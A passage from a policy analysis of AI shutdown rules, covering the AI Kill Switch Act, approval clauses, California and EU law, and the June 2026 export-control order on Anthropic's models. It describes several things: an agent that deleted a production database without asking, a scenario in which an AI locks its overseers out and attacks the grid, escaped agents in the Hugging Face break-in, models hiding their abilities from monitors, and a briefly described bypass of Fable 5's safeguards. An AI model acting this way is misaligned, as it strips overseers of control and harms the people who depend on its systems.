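5. Stepwise widening. The regulator should set a limit on users or computing power and raise it only after approving the results in writing. Merely filing a report, as under Zoox's 50-vehicle cap, should not be enough. Publishing the weights should never be one of the steps, because the regulator could not reverse it.

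6. Change of owner. The developer should need consent before it sells the model and before anyone buys the developer. It should also name a successor that could take over the controls if it failed.

7. End date and final duties. The approval should say when new sales stop, when all use stops, and what proof the developer must then provide. The duty to keep control should last until the final copy has stopped, even if the approval has already expired.

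| Event | Nuro, 2020 | Zoox demonstration, 2025 | Possible rule for an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Within 24 hours; detailed data up to 7 days later | Within 1 business day; video as soon as practicable | Serious harm involving the model: 24 hours, with logs up to 7 days later |
| Crash or injury abroad | No duty | Within 72 hours, if a similar vehicle of the company's was involved | Serious harm from the same model in another country: 72 hours |
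| Lost connection | In the 90-day report, if it affected a remote takeover | Monthly, if it lasted more than 15 seconds | A local copy that misses a scheduled renewal: monthly, or within 24 hours if it is still running after its licence expired |
| Routine operation | Every 90 days | Monthly | Monthly at first, then every 90 days |
| What became of each unit | No duty | Yearly, with proof within 15 days of the end | Yearly list of copies, with proof of deletion within 15 days of the end |

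Drafters can easily forget the duty to report harm abroad, though including it takes little effort. A developer usually sells the same model in many countries, so a fault that first appears in Brazil may affect American customers the next day.

### A sample clause

The following clause covers transfer, shutdown, loss of control and succession. The time limits are only illustrations.

> (1) The Developer must not give anyone else the weights of the Model, or of any model it has derived from them, by sale, licence, loan, publication or other means, unless the Regulator has consented in writing.
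>
> (2) While any registered copy can run, the Developer must be able to stop it. On receiving a valid order to stop a copy, the Developer must do so within one hour if the copy is on computers the Developer controls, and by the end of the current licence term if it is not.
>
> (3) If the Developer learns that an unregistered copy exists, or that it can no longer stop a registered copy, it must tell the Regulator within 24 hours and accept no new customers until the Regulator agrees.
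>
> (4) These duties continue after the approval ends. Before the Developer changes owner or ceases trading, it must give a successor approved by the Regulator the means to perform them.

The word "registered" in the second paragraph is a compromise. If the duty covered every copy, a developer would be in breach as soon as a thief took the weights, however good its security, and would have a reason to hide the theft. But limiting the duty to registered copies excludes the stolen one, which is probably the most dangerous. The third paragraph still requires the developer to report the theft, but the ban on new customers gives it a reason to delay. A regulator could reduce that incentive by promising a quick decision to developers that report promptly.

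"Learns" is also weak, because a developer that monitors badly will learn little. Adding "or should have learned" would help, but the regulator would then have to prove what a competent developer would have noticed. A duty to check the register at fixed intervals is easier to enforce.

The one-hour limit starts only when the developer receives an order, so it would not have shortened a delay like OpenAI's in September 2026. The clause also does not specify who may issue a "valid order", so another part of the approval or the law has to.

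For copies on customers' machines, the time limit is the licence term, which the developer chooses. A developer that issued ten-year licences would comply with the clause but have almost no control over those copies, so the approval needs to set a maximum term for each type of customer.

The fourth paragraph is the hardest to enforce, because a failing developer may have no money or staff for a handover. A regulator can reduce this risk by requiring the developer to choose the successor, pay it and test the handover before release. But the successor then needs access to the keys, or a reliable way to obtain them, which gives thieves a second target.

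The first paragraph, however it is worded, can't stop a rival from distilling the model, because the developer has not given anyone the weights and did not derive the new model. The regulator could require the developer to look for customers who are distilling the model, but it can't treat the rival's model as a copy under the developer's control.

### A vehicle cannot be copied

NHTSA's terms work partly because vehicles are easy to count. Each has an identification number, and Zoox must report every year which of its demonstration vehicles are still on the road. A cap of 2,500 vehicles a year also limits how much harm a fault can do. A cap on copies of a model would achieve much less, because one copy on a large computer cluster can serve far more people than a hundred copies on small machines. An AI approval should cap users, requests or computing power instead.

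Losing control of one vehicle also matters much less than losing control of one copy of a model. If someone stole a Zoox robotaxi, the company would still control the rest of its fleet, and the thief would have a single vehicle that needed charging and repairs. Someone who stole a model's weights could make thousands of copies within days. Controlling 4,999 of 5,000 copies would be an excellent record for a vehicle fleet, but for a model the one missing copy could defeat the purpose of the condition.

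Disposal is also harder to prove for an AI system than for a vehicle, which can be crushed. A customer that certifies it has deleted its copy may still have a backup, so a regulator should prefer copies that stop working unless their licence is renewed.

The same difference makes the inventory checks used for arms less effective for AI models. A buyer that secretly passes on a missile no longer has it, so an inspector with a list of serial numbers can discover the loss. A customer that passes on a model's weights keeps its own copy, so an inspector would find nothing missing.

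## Defining who is bound by a duty to keep a shutdown capability

An approval binds the company that receives it, so its terms can refer simply to "the Developer". A general law has to define whom it binds, and a poor definition can miss the companies least able to stop their models. The most detailed American attempt is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Lieu and Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face.

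### What the bill would require

The bill gives the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency CISA, 90 days after enactment to write rules for "covered entities". Each of these companies would have to maintain the technical capability to do four things:

- stop inference of its covered technology
- end users' access to it
- suspend an account, user or pattern of use that the company or the department identifies as posing a risk of a serious incident or a breach of the law or the terms of service
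- shut the technology down.

The bill does not explain how stopping inference differs from shutting down, so the rules would have to define the difference. The bill also does not require companies to monitor or update their models, though a company that never examines its traffic could hardly identify a risky pattern of use.

The department must consider requiring gentler measures as well, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. This closely follows O'Brien and colleagues' approach, and the bill uses their term "deployment corrections". But the department could consider these measures and decide not to require them.

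CISA's voluntary standards for shutting down a model are due 180 days after enactment, so companies could be under the duty for three months before CISA advises them on how to meet it.

A more serious weakness is that a violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count under the bill if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose shutdown tool failed in an emergency could argue that it hadn't broken any rule, as long as it repaired the tool within a month. Because the 30 days start only on discovery, the company would also have little reason to look for defects beforehand.

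### Incidents, orders and penalties

The bill defines four kinds of "covered incident". One is unintended conduct by a model that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage. The other three have no minimum harm: interference with a lawful instruction to shut the model down; the model hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

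Read literally, that last category is very broad. *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (Lieu, 2026) describes an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April and then wrote that it should have asked first. The same act by a covered model would probably count as a loss of control, even if the company restored the database from a backup within an hour.

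A company has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. That is slow for an emergency power, because the department can't respond to an incident it hasn't heard about. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, so a similar attack could end well before the report was due.

Once the department determines that a covered incident has occurred, it can order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. It must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill's text requires a covered incident, not just a risk, although Lieu describes the power as applying to a model that "poses a catastrophic risk". A newly discovered way around a model's safeguards, like the one behind the export-control order of June 2026, might not justify an order until it led to an incident.

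The company must comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where it can, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The department must then verify this by audit, inspection or other means.

A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but must obey the order in the meantime. The department has five days to decide, and if it doesn't reply, the request fails. The company also has 60 days from the date of the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one, so a company that had repaired its model could not be sure when it would be allowed to restart it.

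The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that earns $500 million a year from a model takes in about $1.4 million a day, so defying an emergency order could cost it more than 14 times its daily revenue. But if the model earns $7.3 billion a year, the maximum penalty equals daily revenue, and a company earning more than that would lose more money each day by obeying the order than by defying it. For the largest developers, the stronger threat is probably that the Attorney General can ask a court to intervene.

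The bill excludes incidents that happen during red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its faults) or "other structured testing". The break-in at Hugging Face began inside such a test (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). One could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion still applied. The sponsors nevertheless present the bill as addressing the problems that the break-in caused (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026).

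### Where the bill stands

At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If that fails, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Lieu will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat.

John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act is a separate proposal in the Senate. On 16 September Kennedy tried to advance it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Rand Paul objected. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul warned that an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would need a kill switch for "drug prescription analysis". *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc,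 2026) reports that senators of both parties had already expected no AI bill to advance.

### Three firms

Lieu and Moran's bill avoids Paul's problem by covering only large companies and expensive models. A "covered technology" is an AI system built with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company falls under the bill if it meets three tests:

1. It operates a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one.
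2. It makes the technology available to others through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism".
3. It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

Alder, Birch and Cedar are three invented firms. Each used $150 million of computing power to build a model and earned $600 million from it last year. Alder only hosts its model. Birch hosts its model and also publishes the weights. Cedar only publishes the weights and earns its money from licence fees and support contracts.

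Alder clearly meets all three tests, and it can comply because every copy runs on computers it controls.

Birch also meets them because of its hosted service, but it is unclear what Birch must be able to stop. If the duty covers every copy of the model, Birch can't comply, because strangers have already downloaded it. If the duty covers only the copies on Birch's servers, Birch can comply fully while thousands of other copies keep running. A court would probably choose the narrower reading, since the broader one is impossible to comply with.

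Cedar probably fails the second test. It makes its model available to others, but courts often read a closing phrase such as "other similar mechanism" in light of the examples before it. Here the examples are an interface and a hosted service, which both keep the model on the provider's computers, while a download does not. Rep. Ted Lieu said in a CNBC interview that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which he called a "difficult problem" (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

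| Firm | Does the bill bind it? | What it can stop | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder (hosts only) | Yes | Every copy | Nothing, unless someone steals the weights |
| Birch (hosts and publishes) | Yes, because of its hosted service | Copies on its own servers | Every downloaded copy |
| Cedar (publishes only) | Probably not | Any copy it runs itself | Every downloaded copy |

Suppose somebody downloads Birch's model and the copy causes $200 million of damage. The department could order Birch to shut down its hosted service, which would cut off all of Birch's customers and leave the harmful copy running. The requirement that orders be proportionate should rule out such an order, but the department would then have no useful order to give Birch.

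The definition also slightly favours releases that nobody can reverse. Birch could escape the duty by closing its hosted service and continuing to publish. Few firms would give up hosting revenue just to avoid a shutdown rule, but a firm undecided between hosting and publishing would have one more reason to publish.

The bill still gives some control over Cedar's model through other companies. A cloud provider that hosted the model and earned $500 million from it would have to be able to stop its own copies, even though it had not built the model. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, notes that the bill is broader than the state laws because it applies to companies whose systems incorporate a covered model. She thinks the revenue threshold will exclude ordinary businesses that only use such systems.

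Both thresholds could also exclude dangerous models. If "such technology" in the revenue test means one particular model, a model that goes on sale in January 2027 can't bring its developer under the bill until January 2028, by which time a newer model may have replaced it. The rules would have to count a company's models together to avoid this.

The computing threshold has a similar problem, because the bill doesn't specify which date's cloud prices apply. If prices halved, Alder's $150 million of computing power would cost $75 million, and its model might no longer be covered. A model distilled from Alder's could also stay far below the $100 million threshold, unless the rules added the cost of the original.

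### Changing the definition later

The department must update the definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days and then every year. Among other factors, it must consider how companies make their weights available. It could therefore try to bring Cedar under the bill by removing the requirement for an interface or hosted service.

But changing the definition wouldn't give Cedar control over copies others had downloaded. If the duty covered those copies, Cedar would be in breach as soon as the rule took effect. If it applied only to future releases, Cedar would have to stop publishing weights, so the new definition would in effect ban large open-weight models.

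A court might not let CISA forbid companies from releasing weights. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to make a decision of great economic and political significance. An instruction to consider how companies release weights is weak evidence that Congress meant to give CISA that power.

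### Two ways to write the duty

Legislators therefore have to decide whether the duty should follow control or whether control should be a condition of release. The two rules can look very similar on paper:

The operator's duty requires anyone who runs a covered model for others to be able to stop every copy they run. The release condition bars anyone from releasing a covered model unless they can stop every copy of it.

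Requiring operators to keep a shutdown capability places little burden on a hosting company and adds only modest safety. The duty can make the company prepare and test a shutdown procedure, which an authority could then order it to use, but it does nothing to control a model that someone has published.

A release condition closes that gap by banning open weights without mentioning them. It would still allow a sealed copy with an expiring licence, if the regulator accepted the lock as reliable. Legislators who want to ban open weights should say so openly, so that people who would lose from the ban, such as Hugging Face's investigators, can object.

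Users can also turn to foreign models, which limits what a national release condition can achieve. By August, US officials were debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

Kennedy's proposal sounds like a release condition. He described it as a rule that anyone who sells an advanced model in the US must include a kill switch. The companies, not the government, would decide when to use it. A rule limited to sales might not cover Cedar, which gives its weights away and charges for other things.

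### California's vetoed bill

California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have barred developers from training a covered model unless they could promptly carry out a "full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and any modified versions, but only where the developer controlled them. Developers of open-weight models had objected to earlier wording that could have made them responsible for other people's copies.

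Unlike the federal bill, SB 1047 applied whether or not the developer hosted its model or earned money from it. Cedar would have needed to be able to stop its model during training and testing, but after publication the duty would have covered only the copies it still controlled.

A separate provision barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon. Cedar could therefore have published a model that seemed reasonably safe, but not one that it knew could help a novice build such a weapon. The provision is a better basis for restricting open weights than a shutdown duty, because it depends on how dangerous the model is. But it relies on tests before release, which can miss hazards.

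The trade association NetChoice objected in *Flicking the Kill Switch on California’s AI Leadership* that the bill imposed "kill switches" based on hypothetical risks and held developers liable for what criminals did with their models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. The same criticism applies to the $100 million threshold in the federal bill.

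### The laws that exist

The European Union's AI Act does not require providers of general-purpose models to keep the ability to shut them down. Under Article 93, however, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since August 2026.

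The power also applies to providers of open-weight models. In European product law, a withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall aims to take back or disable what people already have. Cedar could comply with a withdrawal by deleting its download page, but it could not comply with a recall, even under threat of a fine.

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency and reporting. California's 2025 law, SB 53, makes large developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. The federal bill should include a similarly short deadline for urgent cases.

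SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published safety framework, but it does not impose a shutdown duty. A developer that promised in its framework to keep its models stoppable would be bound by that promise, though it could also leave the promise out. The law defines developers by the computing power they use for training, so it covers Cedar as well as Alder.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Must the company be able to stop its model? | Effect on Cedar |
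|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In committee | Yes, if it offers the model as a service | Probably none |
| SB 1047, California | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes, for copies it controls | A duty before release, and a ban on release if the risk is unreasonable |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force | No, but the Commission can order a withdrawal or recall | Can stop publishing, but cannot retrieve copies |
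| SB 53, California | In force | Only if it promises this in its safety framework | Must publish a framework and report incidents |

States might still add a shutdown duty. According to Broadband Breakfast, the original version of the FRONTIER Act, another bill before Congress, would bar them from imposing new substantive obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, a list that doesn't include shutdown. In November, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, proposed keeping state laws that protect people more than the federal law would, but she had not yet published the wording.

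### Whether the switch is itself a target

Critics of the AI Kill Switch Act argue that a mandatory shutdown switch for a model would also help anyone who wanted to cause an outage. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion article, calls such a switch a deliberately engineered vulnerability. As AI agents become part of banks, power grids and water systems, an attacker who gained control of the switch could disrupt all of them at once. An attacker might also stop the models defending a company's network just before breaking into it.

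The article's main precedent is the Clipper Chip, a device that the US National Security Agency developed to encrypt phone calls while guaranteeing the government access. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze demonstrated a flaw that let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. CyberScoop instead describes a flaw found that year as letting unauthorised people exploit the government's backdoor. Blaze's finding makes the Clipper Chip better evidence that determined users can defeat a mandatory control than that outsiders can seize it.

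The article acknowledges another limit to the comparison, which is that the Clipper Chip put the secrecy of calls at risk, while a kill switch threatens the availability of a service. Customers notice an outage at once and can often reverse it, but even a short one could be dangerous in a hospital.

In the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), lawyers and technologists also argue that the switch would not solve the problem its supporters fear. The article describes a scenario in which an AI changes the passwords on its servers to lock out the people in charge, then attacks the power grid. A switch that depended on those passwords would be useless, so the means of stopping a model must not depend on anything the model can alter.

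The sponsors have answered mainly by pointing out how common such controls are. Lieu notes that factories, subways, power grids and jet skis have kill switches, and that iPhone owners can erase a stolen phone remotely. The iPhone is his best example because an attacker who takes over an owner's account could also misuse the erase command, yet most people consider the protection worth the risk. But a stolen shutdown control could affect millions of customers rather than one phone owner.

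Lieu doesn't address attackers directly in that article, but he stresses that the government would restrict a model first and shut it down only if nothing less would work. The bill also requires the department to consider the danger to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems. These provisions could reduce the damage from a mistaken order, but an attacker who controlled the switch could ignore them.

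How much the objection matters depends on where the model runs. Alder's administrators can already turn off its servers, so an attacker with their access could too, even without a shutdown law. The law would add risk mainly if it led Alder to put previously separate services under one central control. But if a hospital runs a local copy, a remote stop gives outsiders a way to interrupt a system that might otherwise have no outside connection.

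The critics' argument is therefore weaker against the bill, which mostly covers hosted models, than against a release condition that requires a lock in every local copy. A regulator that imposes such a condition should require a digital signature on every stop order, and approval from more than one person for an order that affects many customers. It should also prefer expiring licences over a permanently open channel for stop commands, at least where a delay of a few days is acceptable.

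Foreign customers may object to the switch even if no attacker ever reaches it, because they fear a lawful order from Washington to use it. CyberScoop asks which foreign government would want American agents that an American company must be able to stop. The worry predates the bill. The day before Lieu and Moran introduced it, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" on American technology, according to *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026).

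## Deciding who may order a shutdown: the export-control order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government used export-control law to restrict two of Anthropic's models, and the company switched both off worldwide within hours. Anthropic already had the control that it would have needed under a rule requiring developers to keep control of deployed systems. The dispute was over whether the government should have been able to make the company use that control, and what evidence it should have needed to do so.

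### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was the public version, with classifiers to block dangerous requests about hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who defend computer systems. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

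Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government heard about their report, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary.

Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. This covered foreigners living in the US, including Anthropic's own employees. He wrote that the requirement applied "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, as Bloomberg reported in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane says in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had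 roughly 90 minutes to comply.

Lutnick had not told Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A developer that can't tell one group of users from another has to apply a narrow order to all of them. A regulator that expects to restrict a model by country or type of customer should therefore check beforehand that the developer can do it. For nationality, that would mean collecting identity documents from millions of people, which may not be justified for a power the regulator might never use.

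Over the following days, Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, along with those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). Fable 5 stayed off even though it had stronger safeguards, presumably because officials could vet a short list of organisations but not the general public. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

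The withdrawal was conditional on Anthropic's commitments to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke them or "should circumstances change". Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick gave no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

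These terms work much like a continuing-control condition, since Anthropic must keep monitoring and reporting, and may lose permission if it fails to. But the exact commitments remain secret, so nobody outside the company and the government can tell what would count as a breach.

### Two accounts of the danger

The government has never published its evidence, and reporters who saw the letter described it differently. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, while Reuters reported that he cited a risk of military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia using the models. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that one of the rules he relied on applies only when there is an unacceptable risk of this kind. Both reports can be right, because Lutnick seems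 to have asserted the risk that the rule requires without giving facts to support it.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both sides demonstrated the bypass, and the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. He said Anthropic refused, so the government used export controls as a last resort. He also said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable.

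Anthropic called the problem narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the letter, reported that officials had given the company only verbal evidence. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. When Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration of an attack.

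In the formula for the condition's benefit, f is the share of the harm that would happen anyway through substitutes. Anthropic was in effect arguing that f was close to 1, which would mean that withdrawing Fable 5 prevented almost none of the harm.

Its tests are good evidence of what Amazon's researchers had obtained, but weaker evidence of what a skilled attacker might have obtained by refining the same method, since Fable 5 had been public for only three days. An official could reasonably have worried about that possibility. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and the government has produced nothing in public to answer it. On the available evidence, Anthropic's account is more convincing.

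Anthropic eventually trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless programming requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If they thought that of the old safeguards too, it is hard to see why the department needed to act within 90 minutes.

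Officials may have had another reason. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that they feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the government never raised this. If it was the real concern, a better classifier on Fable 5 did little to address it.

The secrecy also made it impossible to rule out a grudge. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. By September relations had improved, and the Commerce Secretary explained in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026) why he now trusted Anthropic: "They've done what we asked." This doesn't prove that Lutnick acted out of hostility in June, but a company that reads his explanation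 could conclude that its standing with the administration matters as much as the safety of its model.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The Commerce Department controls exports of civilian technology with military uses through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Normally, BIS lists the controlled items in public rules. It can also tell a company in an "is informed" letter that a particular export needs a licence. The requirement applies as soon as the company receives the letter, without public consultation.

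BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that these letters often precede public rules. Lutnick's letter was broader than any before it because it covered every foreigner in the world.

BIS can also send a letter with less review than a licence application receives. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional committee in July that they had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and that the law did not require them to. S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler replied that assessing models was CAISI's job. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive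 raised concerns with the White House, but Kessler denied that the decision rested on a phone call.

The letter applied to people inside the US through the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the US as an export to that person's home country. If an Indian engineer opens a controlled file in San Francisco, the file counts as exported to India, unless she is a lawful permanent resident.

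Whether the law covers a hosted model depends on what the government is trying to control. Rozenshtein distinguishes between controlling the model's weights, its outputs, and access to the running model.

| What the government controls | What counts as the export | Who is affected if the model is hosted | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Giving a foreigner the file | Foreign employees who can open the file, but no ordinary users | May exclude researchers the developer needs to repair the model |
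| Outputs | Giving a foreigner controlled information, such as working attack code | Foreign users who get such answers | Most answers are harmless, so a total ban needs proof that the filters fail |
| Access | Letting a foreigner use the model for anything | Every foreign user | The department had long treated remote use of software as outside the law |

Export-control law fits weights best, because they are a file that one person can send to another. But Fable 5's users never received the weights, so a control on weights alone would not have affected those users. To cut them off, Lutnick had to treat either the model's answers or access to the model as an export.

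The order's restriction on remote access is the hardest part to defend. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on a distant server is not an export if the user receives neither the source code nor the underlying technology. Companies have relied on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June, according to Mayer Brown. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Congress thought BIS lacked this power. That inference is reasonable but not strong, because lawmakers sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency may already have, and only the House had passed this one.

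The government has a better argument about the models' outputs. Export rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and working attack code might qualify. Lutnick would still have had to show why stopping a few dangerous answers required banning all use. He also did not identify the controlled items for which the models were supposedly necessary.

A court could have settled some of this. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, partly on the ground that the department had exceeded its authority. But Lutnick withdrew the order within three weeks, so the government can argue that the court has nothing left to decide. An agency can keep using a doubtful power for years by lifting each order before a judge rules on it.

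The government had previously tried a more conventional approach, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which in January 2025 put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list. The rule exempted open-weight models because, according to BIS, the benefits of publishing them "currently outweigh the risks" (quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which it said would have stifled innovation, and stopped enforcing it. Officials had no published rule to apply when they wanted to restrict a model 13 months later.

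Even if the courts accepted Lutnick's reading, export law would be a poor basis for shutdown orders in general, because it covers only what foreigners receive. An update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic harms Americans who use the model at home, without any export. The June order cut Americans off from Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. If the company had been able to check nationality, Americans would have kept access to the model even if a fault in it endangered them.

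Export law is also little help once a developer has published a model's weights, because a letter to the developer would come too late. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

### Licensing in practice

Ten days before the letter, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme. Developers can give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on trusted partners who may use it early. Trump also gave officials 60 days to design a classified process for deciding which models the scheme covers. The order states that it creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

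The administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. It was still secret in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed even the models the framework covered as unknown.

The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is an early example of how the scheme worked. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company a green light for a broad launch.

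The Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that these events amount to licensing without a law authorizing it. The government decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public may have it. The article's evidence that OpenAI gave way out of fear is circumstantial, mainly the two-week gap between the Anthropic letter and the GPT-5.6 launch. OpenAI described the staged release as a short-term step towards wider access.

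Kessler's testimony is stronger evidence. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. Kessler, who can send the next letter, was telling developers what might happen if they declined a voluntary review.

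The administration's denial is correct in a narrow sense. A licensing law makes it illegal to release a model without permission, and OpenAI would have broken no law by launching GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. But it would have risked receiving a letter that evening that could have taken the model offline for weeks. The difference is small for a company that depends on keeping its best model available.

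The difference matters more for the developer's rights. Under a licensing law, applicants are normally told what they have to show, are entitled to a decision and can challenge a refusal. A developer that agrees to a request has no refusal to challenge. By denying that it runs a licensing scheme, the administration also avoids having to give developers these protections.

As a customer, the US government has meanwhile claimed a veto over shutdowns. In a national security memorandum issued three days after the executive order, the administration told agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or materially alter AI systems that troops depend on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* contrasts this with the June export-control order, which made Anthropic do to allied governments what the memorandum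 forbids companies to do to the US.

A continuing-control condition requires the developer to be able to stop every copy, so it could easily conflict with that memorandum. An approval should either exclude military systems or state whose consent the developer needs before stopping one. If it excludes them, the military has to provide its own way to stop a faulty copy.

### Whether weights are speech

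In the US, a rule that requires permission before publication faces another legal hurdle, the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", which stop people from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. If model weights are speech, a regulator that forbids a developer to publish them is imposing a prior restraint.

The main precedent concerns encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption program and a paper describing it. Export rules required him to get permission from the State Department, which refused. As a Lawfare article recounts, a district court held that both the paper and the program's source code were speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government loosened its rules before a final ruling.

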